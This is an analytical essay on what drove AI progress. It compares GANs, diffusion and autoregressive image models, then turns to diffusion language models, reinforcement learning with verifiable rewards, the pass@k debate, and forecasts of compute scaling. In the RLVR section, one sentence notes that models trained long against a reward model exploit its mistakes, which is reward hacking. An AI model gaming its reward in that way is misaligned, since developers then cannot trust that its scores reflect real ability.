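Gwern thinks diffusion replaced GANs by accident. In *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, he notes that the usual explanation, that GANs are unstable and scale badly, is based on papers about small models from years before. BigGAN's developers had trained it on about 300 million images, 300 times as many as in ImageNet, without retuning it, and it became more stable. Andrew Brock, who led that work, told Gwern he had stopped because his interests changed, not because of any problem with BigGAN.

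Gwern and a group of hobbyists ran a similar test in 2020, training two kinds of GAN on a combined set of about 110 million photographs, faces and anime images. Neither GAN collapsed, but both produced poor-quality images. Gwern attributes this to a bug in one and to a design that suits only simple subjects in the other. He later asked other researchers for examples of large GAN runs that had failed, and received none.

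In late 2022 he predicted that GANs would work well if anyone put real effort into scaling them, and would generate pictures much faster than competing methods. He also said he couldn't tell pictures made by Google's diffusion model Imagen from those made by its autoregressive model Parti. In his view, the successful systems had compute, data and parameters in common, and the choice of method mattered little.

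StyleGAN-T, a GAN that Nvidia and the University of Tübingen presented in January 2023, generates images from captions in about a tenth of a second. Its FID on MS-COCO was 13.90 (lower is better), slightly worse than GLIDE's. Two months later, researchers at POSTECH, Carnegie Mellon and Adobe presented GigaGAN, which has a billion parameters. Its FID was 9.09, better than DALL-E 2's and slightly better than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had used somewhat more training compute. GigaGAN generated a 512 × 512 pixel image in 0.13 seconds.

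So Gwern was right that a large GAN could learn to draw from captions, but it was harder than he had suggested. Simply enlarging an existing GAN, StyleGAN, made it unstable, so GigaGAN needed a redesigned network. The GigaGAN paper also conceded that its pictures did not yet look as good as DALL-E 2's, regardless of FID. R3GAN, from late 2024, used a more stable loss and dropped most of the tricks that GANs had accumulated. Its FID on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels was 2.09, almost the same as Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with diffusion in 2021, but diffusion had improved further since then.

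These results make it hard to call diffusion strictly necessary. They are weaker evidence of how much diffusion's absence would have delayed progress, because StyleGAN-T and GigaGAN came out nine and eleven months after DALL-E 2 and could use captioned datasets and text encoders that other image researchers had prepared. But if diffusion had failed in 2020, more people would presumably have worked on GANs, and GigaGAN might have arrived sooner.

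Some diffusion systems now use GAN training. For SDXL Turbo, released in 2023, Stability AI used a discriminator to train an existing diffusion model to make a picture in one to four steps. This removes most of the speed advantage that Gwern had counted in favor of GANs.

### Whether autoregressive models could have done it

Autoregressive models are the more convincing substitute, because they caught up with diffusion almost immediately. In March 2022, a few weeks before DALL-E 2, Meta presented Make-A-Scene, an autoregressive model that can also follow a rough layout drawn by the user. It scored 11.84 (lower is better) on a test that excluded pictures resembling the training data, between GLIDE's 12.89 and DALL-E 2's 10.87.

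Parti followed from Google in June. It is essentially DALL-E's approach with a better autoencoder, one that again trained partly as a GAN, and with up to 20 billion parameters. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a survey of image generators, gives its FID as 7.23, the best among the text-to-image models it compares. Imagen had scored 7.27 a month earlier. The published scores on MS-COCO, none of them from models trained on that dataset, look like this:

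| System | Method | Date | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | autoregressive | February 2021 | about 28 |
| GLIDE | diffusion | December 2021 | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | April 2022 | 10.39 |
| Imagen | diffusion | May 2022 | 7.27 |
| Parti | autoregressive | June 2022 | 7.23 |
| StyleGAN-T | GAN | January 2023 | 13.90 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | March 2023 | 9.09 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Nichol and colleagues got GLIDE's best FID with a guidance scale of 1.5, but people liked its pictures best at 3. Some GANs trained on MS-COCO itself scored below 10 in 2021, though their pictures were clearly worse than DALL-E 2's.

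This evidence suggests that without diffusion, good pictures from captions would have come months later, with two qualifications. First, Parti's biggest version needs 40 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than any home graphics card had in 2022, while Stable Diffusion ran on ordinary ones. A smaller autoregressive model might have worked, since Parti's version with 3 billion parameters still scored 8.10. Second, Google released no version of Parti, whereas people could download Stable Diffusion and build on it. That probably did as much to spread image generation as the model's quality did.

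Parti and Make-A-Scene, two alternatives to diffusion from 2022, also used classifier-free guidance, a technique from diffusion research that gives up variety for quality. Without diffusion, someone would probably have found another way to do this, since GANs already had one and language models can do it by favoring their most probable tokens. But the 2022 systems borrowed the technique from diffusion, much as URIAL's prompt borrowed from chatbots trained with RLHF.

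Later work has strengthened the case for autoregressive models. Visual autoregressive modeling (VAR), which researchers at Peking University and ByteDance presented in 2024, first predicts a tiny version of the picture, then successively larger ones, producing all the tokens of each size together instead of one by one. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, this lowered the FID from 18.65 for an ordinary autoregressive model to 1.73. DiT, a leading diffusion transformer, had an FID of 2.27, though with about a third as many parameters.

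VAR also shows how close diffusion and autoregressive models can be. Ho and colleagues had observed in 2020 that diffusion resembles autoregressive generation in an unusual order. A diffusion model generates the coarse features of a picture before the fine ones, while DALL-E generates the picture from the top left corner to the bottom right. VAR predicts tokens as DALL-E does, but in the coarse-to-fine order of diffusion.

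The most prominent example came in March 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card describes it as an autoregressive model, unlike DALL-E, meaning the later versions that used diffusion. The new generator followed detailed requests and wrote legible text far better than DALL-E 3, the diffusion model it replaced. OpenAI didn't publish its size or training compute, so the improvement can't be credited to the method alone. The company also didn't explain how the tokens become pixels. A sample image in its announcement showed a whiteboard diagram of a transformer feeding into a diffusion stage, which many readers took as a hint that diffusion still produced the final image.

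Diffusion remained common elsewhere. Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction along a straight path from noise to picture. In 2025, developers therefore had at least two methods that could produce excellent pictures, and the choice depended on speed, cost and whether the same model also had to handle text.

### Video

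The substitutes for diffusion look weaker for video than for still images. At DALL-E's 1,024 tokens per image, a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second would take 245,760 tokens. The model would have to predict them in order, and an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Better compression shortens the sequence but doesn't remove the problem. A diffusion model refines the whole clip at every step, so it can correct the beginning and the end together. Each pass takes a lot of computation, but 50 passes may be enough.

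OpenAI's report on Sora, its video generator announced in February 2024, describes it as a diffusion transformer that works on compressed patches of video. Google's 2025 report on Veo 3 says it applies diffusion jointly to compressed video and sound. In 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built CogVideo, an autoregressive transformer with about 9 billion parameters. The Tsinghua group switched to diffusion for its successor, CogVideoX, which it built with the company Zhipu AI in 2024. A team has some reason to stay with the kind of model it already knows how to build, so the switch is fairly good evidence that diffusion worked better for the group.

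Video generation can also work without diffusion. Google's VideoPoet, from December 2023, was an autoregressive model that made short clips, and judges often preferred them to clips from the diffusion models it was tested against. Sora, OpenAI's diffusion model, also provided evidence for the role of scale. In OpenAI's samples, the same clip improved from a smear to a convincing dog in the snow as training compute increased. Without diffusion, good video would probably have taken longer to arrive than good pictures did, but no experiment has measured how much longer.

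### Text

Diffusion wasn't necessary for the chatbots that started the boom. GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama models all generate text one token at a time, without diffusion.

Researchers have since built language models that use diffusion. Adding bell-curve noise to words makes little sense, so most of these models hide words instead. During training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with blanks, and the network learns to fill them in. To write, the model starts with a passage of blanks and fills in many at each step, keeping the tokens to which it assigns the highest probability. Such a model could write faster than an autoregressive one, because it needs fewer passes than there are tokens, and it can use the words on both sides of a blank.

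LLaDA, a diffusion language model that researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group presented in February 2025, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored about the same as Llama 3 8B on a broad test of knowledge, although Llama had trained on roughly six times as much text. In May, Google DeepMind showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, that produced more than 1,400 tokens per second and matched the company's small autoregressive model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on several coding tests. This made diffusion a promising way to speed up text generation, but Gemini Diffusion got 40 percent right on a set of hard science questions, against 57 percent for Flash-Lite.

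## Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning changes the answer

phdead made the case for scale in 2022, and most of the evidence on RLHF comes from models no later than GPT-4. Since OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, developers have put a growing share of their effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If RLVR did something that larger models could not have done, an explanation that fits GPT-3 may not fit the models of 2025.

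### How RLVR works

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model that predicts people's preferences, whereas in RLVR it comes from a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the language model's final number with the known one, and for a coding task it runs the code against a set of tests.

Training repeats a short loop. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. The checker gives an attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable, and the updated model tries the next problems. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sets the size of each adjustment by comparing an attempt with the others in its group:

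advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which in practice means one with a lot of pretraining.

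The model learns to reason by trial and error. Attempts that break a problem into steps, check a result or start again after a mistake succeed more often, so training reinforces those habits. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which it made by applying RLVR directly to a base model, without example solutions or human preferences. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and its score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

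A model trained for a long time against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A good checker is harder to exploit, so developers can train against it for longer. But many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no answer key for a checker to use. For these, developers now also write rubrics, lists of criteria that another model uses to grade the output, which brings RLVR closer to RLHF again.

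Much of the work is building tasks for models to train on. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how one project, SWE-rebench, made exercises from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept a change only if at least one test failed without it, every such test passed with it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks. Other companies build copies of shopping or delivery websites for agents to practice on, at about $20,000 each. This work is usually counted as part of scale.

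### Whether RLVR descends from RLHF

If RLVR grew out of RLHF, people who credit RLHF could claim some of the later progress too. The two methods do share techniques. Tülu 3, the paper that gave RLVR its name, kept the RLHF objective and replaced the reward model with a checking function. GRPO is a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Both methods also need software that switches between generating text with a large model and training it, and by 2024 the big laboratories had several years of practice at this.

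But PPO came from work on simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers had rewarded programs for winning games long before anyone applied RLHF to language models. In March 2022, the month of the InstructGPT paper, researchers at Stanford and Google presented STaR, in which a model writes out solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains on them. Later that year, a Salesforce group rewarded a code model for passing tests. Neither method needed human preferences. Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, also came from games, having built poker programs that beat professionals.

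R1-Zero is the best evidence that RLVR can work alone, though it isn't perfectly clean because DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models. RLHF probably made RLVR easier to build, but RLVR could probably have been built without it.

### The case for a new technique

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining a GPT model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, the likely starting point for o1. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Across several tests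 and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors.

Ho and Berg suggest this gain may be larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That is doubtful if the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues put that advantage at 352-fold for 2023 budgets, though they measured text prediction, not performance on these tests.

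The method has several weak points. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 started from, there are few models to fit a curve to, and the curve doesn't account for improvements in pretraining. Reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so part of the gain comes from using more compute on every question. The factor of 10 doesn't apply everywhere, since about a tenth of the tests Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at one test of creative fiction.

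A second argument is that OpenAI seems to have improved its models for a long time without a better base model. Kourabi and Patel report in a trade newsletter, without giving a source, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI doesn't say which base model each product uses, so outsiders guess from prices and knowledge cutoff dates. An OpenAI developer did say in a 2025 interview that the standard GPT-4.1 reused an older pretrained model.

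Better evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own collection that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 and 40 percent, respectively. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the data and found that the loss fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. The total drop over those three and a half years was about 0.08, no more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

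OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting this code between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the much larger GPT-4.5. In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. That progress was large. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model solved 74 percent of AIME problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. By the end of 2025, experts who compared GPT-5.2's work with a human professional's on tasks from 44 occupations rated the model's work as good or better 71 percent of the time.

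These data show only that the models' bases were about equally good at this test, not that the models shared one base. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Running costs can also fall while the loss stays flat, and GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-4.

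GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better at coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In Epoch AI's illustrative example, spending $2 million on new post-training methods after $20 million of pretraining could match what had previously taken $200 million of pretraining.

OpenAI was probably an extreme case, though. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs in the same period, and that Google likely used less than 5 percent as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it.

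### The case that it is scaling under another name

Ord accepts that reasoning models are much better but attributes most of the improvement to longer thinking. Using the same data as Ho and Berg, he compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumed that the second was the first with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 can answer with different amounts of thinking, so Ord plotted its score against the number of tokens it wrote and measured how far Claude 3.5 fell below the resulting line. This gap is the gain from training when both models write answers of the same length. The rest of the improvement comes from Claude 3.7 writing up to 30 times as much.

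| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| A mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to training, which they credited with everything Claude 3.7 gained with its thinking mode off. But even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so Ord's correction for the extra output seems right.

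The second column of gains is harder to credit to either training or longer reasoning alone. Ord says that reinforcement learning let the model make good use of such long reasoning. Without that training, most of those points would presumably disappear, because an ordinary model told to keep writing tends to repeat itself or drift off topic. Some would remain, since a base model can also use extra compute by answering many times and taking a vote. As with ability and usability in the earlier multiplication example, the credit due to training depends on how it is counted. Training adds little if it is counted first, at a fixed length, but a great deal if it is measured by what would be lost without it.

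Ord also estimated how much additional reinforcement learning improves scores. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of AIME scores, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and one against the compute used in answering. As Ord reads them, a hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. Because the training line is half as steep, he estimates that a rise from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or four factors of ten instead of two. A chart from the launch of o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

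Developers could afford to scale up reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of training, ten times as much adds only 10 percent. Further increases become expensive once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining. xAI appeared to have reached this point by July 2025, based on a chart it showed at the launch of Grok 4. In October 2025, Ord estimated that compute for reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold across the industry while at most doubling the cost of training.

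In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that the returns are poor because reinforcement learning provides so little information per token. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives feedback on whether it was right, which is 1 bit at most. Pretraining therefore supplies roughly 30,000 times as much information per token, and the ratio grows as tasks get longer. Ord adds that these figures are upper limits, and that a bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. He expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas that developers train on, but less of the breadth that came with pretraining.

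The 10,000 figure is only a rough guide. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale. Fitting straight lines to his readings from the two launches gives about 4,000 and 7,000. Both charts use a single competition, and the points may come from successive stages of one training run, in which case they don't necessarily show the best result possible with each amount of compute. Choosing better problems or a better algorithm would also change the slope.

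In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI contradicts Ord, saying that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's figures imply that it takes about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, so tripling reinforcement learning compute would be worth a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI doesn't show a calculation, and Ord's relies on several rough conversions, so neither settles the matter.

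A controlled experiment suggests that no fixed rule can predict the gain from more reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess and found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning produced a larger gain in models that had seen more pretraining data (a correlation of 0.84). If that holds for large language models, the slope Ord read from o1 applies only to o1 and its base model, and the next base model will have a different slope.

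### Whether RLVR adds abilities or brings them out

The dispute over RLHF has recurred over RLVR, with better experiments. It centers on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, but its pass@100 is over 99 percent. If the model always solves eight of the problems after RLVR and never solves the other two, its pass@k is 80 percent for any k. The trained model is far more useful, even though the base model can solve two problems that the trained model cannot.

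In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) outperformed their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. When each had many attempts, the base models matched or outperformed the trained ones. The researchers concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

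One objection is that many attempts let a model get lucky. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and found that the trained models then kept their lead. Other critics argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, and it learned to solve some that its base model failed however often it tried. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can combine two skills from pretraining into a new one. Sun and colleagues found that models suddenly mastered some problems after a long period of failure but made no progress on others.

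Shen and colleagues used chess because it let them know what was in the pretraining data and judge whether a given step of reasoning was good, both of which are hard with ordinary language models. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the written moves of games between human players. They then fine-tuned the models on lines of possible play, so that they would consider several continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and tested the models on 1,480 new puzzles.

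Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1. For all but the smallest models, it hardly changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it, and more pretraining was often a better way to raise that score. These results agree with Yue and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues could also see the probability that a model gave to each legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model had favored from the start, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat.

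Whether raising the probability of a neglected move counts as a new ability depends on the definition. A move with a probability of 4 percent would turn up at least once in 16 tries nearly half the time, so in some sense the model could already find it. But a puzzle needs several such moves in a row, and a model may almost never produce the full sequence even if it can find each move. After training, the models still struggled with lines of more than five moves. They had learned to consider more candidates and choose better among them, but had made much less progress at looking further ahead.

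Much of the result also depended on pretraining. The loss after pretraining predicted the score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then applied RLVR. These models are tiny, but the result fits Lambert's view that the base model limits what post-training can achieve.

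In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 5,000 published models and tested over 2,000 more. For each of six tests, they drew a curve that 98 percent of post-trained models fall below, given the compute used to pretrain their base models, and checked whether later models stayed below it. Later models did so on four tests, to within two percentage points. They repeatedly exceeded the curve in competition mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following precise instructions.

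Small models improved much more in mathematics than on knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best mathematics score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3 to 94 percent between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test made up largely of knowledge questions, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. RLVR can't explain all of the rise in mathematics, because developers also trained later small models on far more text and on solutions written by larger models. When models with the same pretraining budget are compared, the best attainable mathematics score rose mainly at the larger budgets.

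The leaderboard's scoring method probably accounts for part of why post-training seems to transform mathematics while knowledge still depends on scale. On the four stable tests, the leaderboard only checks which listed option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes out its reasoning. On the two that changed, the model writes an answer. That would explain why GPQA looks stable here although Ho and Berg found a ninefold gain on its hardest questions. The study is good evidence that post-training adds little to what a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, and weaker evidence about what it can answer when it does.

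### The years after 2023

Whether scale drove progress therefore depends on the period. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, developers mostly enlarged pretraining, and RLHF used a tiny share of the compute and added little to test scores. From late 2024 through 2025, at least at OpenAI, the gains came from applying RLVR, which had played almost no part before, to base models that were barely improving. phdead's claim that the important ideas all date from 2018 or earlier also fits this period badly. Rewarding success is an old idea, but RLVR also depends on getting language models to write out their reasoning, which researchers only began doing in the early 2020s.

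In December 2024 the change looked as if it might be permanent. Lee's interview *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* describes a speech that month in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it was ending because the internet holds only so much text. Pretraining has since recovered. By Cotra and Denain's fit, the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* dates the new base model to April 2026, and Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) takes the loss figures as confirmation of the claim in its title.

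Pachocki uses the figures to argue for something close to the scale view. He says pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring them out. GPT-4 could already make some use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. The company had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI's reasoning training was presumably improving over the same months, however, and Mowshowitz objects that two things that both improve over time will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. A lower loss also doesn't mean that compute alone was responsible. The company attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in both research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common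 AI Safety Limits*.

The scale view could still explain progress in 2024 and 2025 if compute for reinforcement learning counts as scale, since that compute grew far faster than pretraining compute ever had. But developers had no reason to use it until RLVR gave them a method that improved with more compute, as the transformer had for pretraining.

The chess experiments suggest how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When total compute was small, Shen and colleagues got the best results by putting nearly all of it into pretraining. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weak model, wasted compute, and so did continuing to pretrain a model that was already strong enough to learn from its own attempts.

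## What each answer implies for forecasts of AI

Forecasting AI progress takes more than knowing what has driven it since 2019. If compute, data and methods all keep improving at their past rates, the trend will continue regardless of which contributed most. Their relative contributions matter when one of those rates is about to change, and then a forecaster also has to judge whether the other factors can compensate.

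### If progress came from scale and scale runs out

phdead's 2022 forecast of a slowdown needs four premises:

- Larger models produced most of the recent gains.
- Budgets could not keep growing as they had.
- Better methods would not make up the difference.
- Slower growth in compute would mean slower growth in what models can do.

Only the premise about larger models concerns the past, so the forecast could fail even if phdead was right about GPT-3.

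phdead put the largest training runs of the time at around ten million dollars and wrote that nobody was yet willing to spend billions on one. Developers could not make models a thousand times larger again, as they had in the previous four years. phdead therefore did not expect gains in performance to accelerate, and expected slower growth in the most studied areas, with more of the advances coming in niche uses.

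The claim about size has held up. Google's PaLM, the largest language model of that spring, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. By Forethought's figures, the largest training runs of 2026 use 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, 40 to 400 times as many.

The premise about budgets was less accurate. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to $740 billion for 2026. That money pays for far more than training runs, but it shows that these companies are willing to spend billions on AI.

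The forecast about performance failed. Mathematics and programming, which researchers had studied heavily, were among the areas where models improved most. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task can take a person before models usually fail at it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that progress on this measure sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. By February 2026 models were close to handling tasks that take a person a day, and later that year OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems.

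phdead had called research the "X factor" and allowed that somebody might find a trick that worked at existing budgets. RLVR was close to that. It took little extra training compute at first, and it kept OpenAI's products improving quickly while the base models improved about as slowly as phdead might have expected.

*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, made a similar argument. OpenAI had found that the compute used for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. CSET calculated that if this growth continued, a single leading model would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years, that would be delayed only until May 2027. Chip supply was an even tighter limit, because by the end of 2025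 one model would need every GPU in every data center for three years.

So the trend had to break, and it did. CSET noticed that GPT-3 was already below the trend line. But it forecast that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute, and it advised governments to prioritize talent over computing power. According to CSET's summary, AlphaFold's modest training cost was a possible sign that researchers were turning to specialized systems. A follow-up, CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, still described demand for the largest models as slowing.

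Compute growth slowed from elevenfold a year to about fourfold, which still multiplies compute by 256 in four years. CSET estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $200 million. The largest runs of 2026 use at least twice that much compute and would cost between $0.5 billion and $5 billion each at CSET's prices. Chips have become cheaper since that estimate, so single runs may only recently have reached a billion dollars. CSET called $2 billion "a very high sticker price", though one that a government could afford.

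CSET was right that compute could not keep growing at the old rate, but this did not show how fast it would grow afterwards, which depended on what companies expected to earn. A commenter on phdead's essay had suggested that useful models might bring in revenue to pay for larger ones, but thought it unlikely. ChatGPT made this much more plausible. Someone who gives scale all the credit can easily miss RLHF's part in this, because RLHF added little to test scores but helped make a product that attracted money for more scale.

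Another commenter agreed with phdead that the recent results had needed few new ideas, but concluded that a single new one could therefore bring several more years of improvement, even if invention was slow. phdead replied that decades of basic advances had come before the boom, and that the leap in computation they allowed would not happen again. The commenter's forecast has been more accurate so far, because RLVR was such an idea, but it is only one example and the next could take longer.

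A later version of the argument that scaling will slow down is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company must wait for more computing power. It can rent GPUs worth less than $30 million almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and building one for $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. If these estimates are right, compute will grow more slowly even if investors remain willing to fund it. Whether capabilities will also grow more slowly still depends on phdead's premise about methods.

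### If progress depends on rare breakthroughs

People who credit new methods sometimes conclude that the future of AI can't be forecast at all. They argue that progress needs breakthroughs, that nobody can schedule a breakthrough, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, may therefore be very far away. This argument also assumes that current methods will fall short of AGI, that the missing idea is rare, and that the past is no guide to when it will come.

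Alexander disputes the last of these in his Astral Codex Ten essay of May 2026. He lists the landmarks on the way to current chatbots as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. Skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think that AGI needs something other than a language model. To estimate how soon an advance as large as the transformer might come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things will last about as long as they already have. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait nine more years for an advance that large, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, he expects to wait sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within five.

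These figures follow from a formula by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) sets out the formula and then criticizes it. Under the formula, something has a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. When Y is one third, that chance is 75 percent, so the chance that it ends within another third of its present age is 25 percent. A third of nine years is three years, and a third of sixteen is a little over five.

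The list includes RLHF, but the calculation uses only the ages of the transformer and deep learning. RLHF would matter if an advance of its size were enough. The list is also debatable because it omits backpropagation, the method for working out how each parameter affects a network's error, even though deep learning depends on it.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) estimates an event's chances from its past occurrences. Its method can be used to test how much the choice of landmarks affects the forecast. Suppose landmarks arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and S of them have appeared in T years, counting the one that begins the period. If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of another within m years is 1 − (1 + m/T)^−S. With one landmark, this is Gott's formula.

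| Landmarks counted | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 25% |
| Deep learning and transformer, since 2010 | 29% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and transformer, since 1967 | 14% |
| Deep learning, transformer, RLHF and reasoning, since 2010 | 50% |

Alexander's figure is in the middle of this range, but the chance more than triples from the lowest row to the highest. Someone who thinks RLHF was easy to replace would leave it out.

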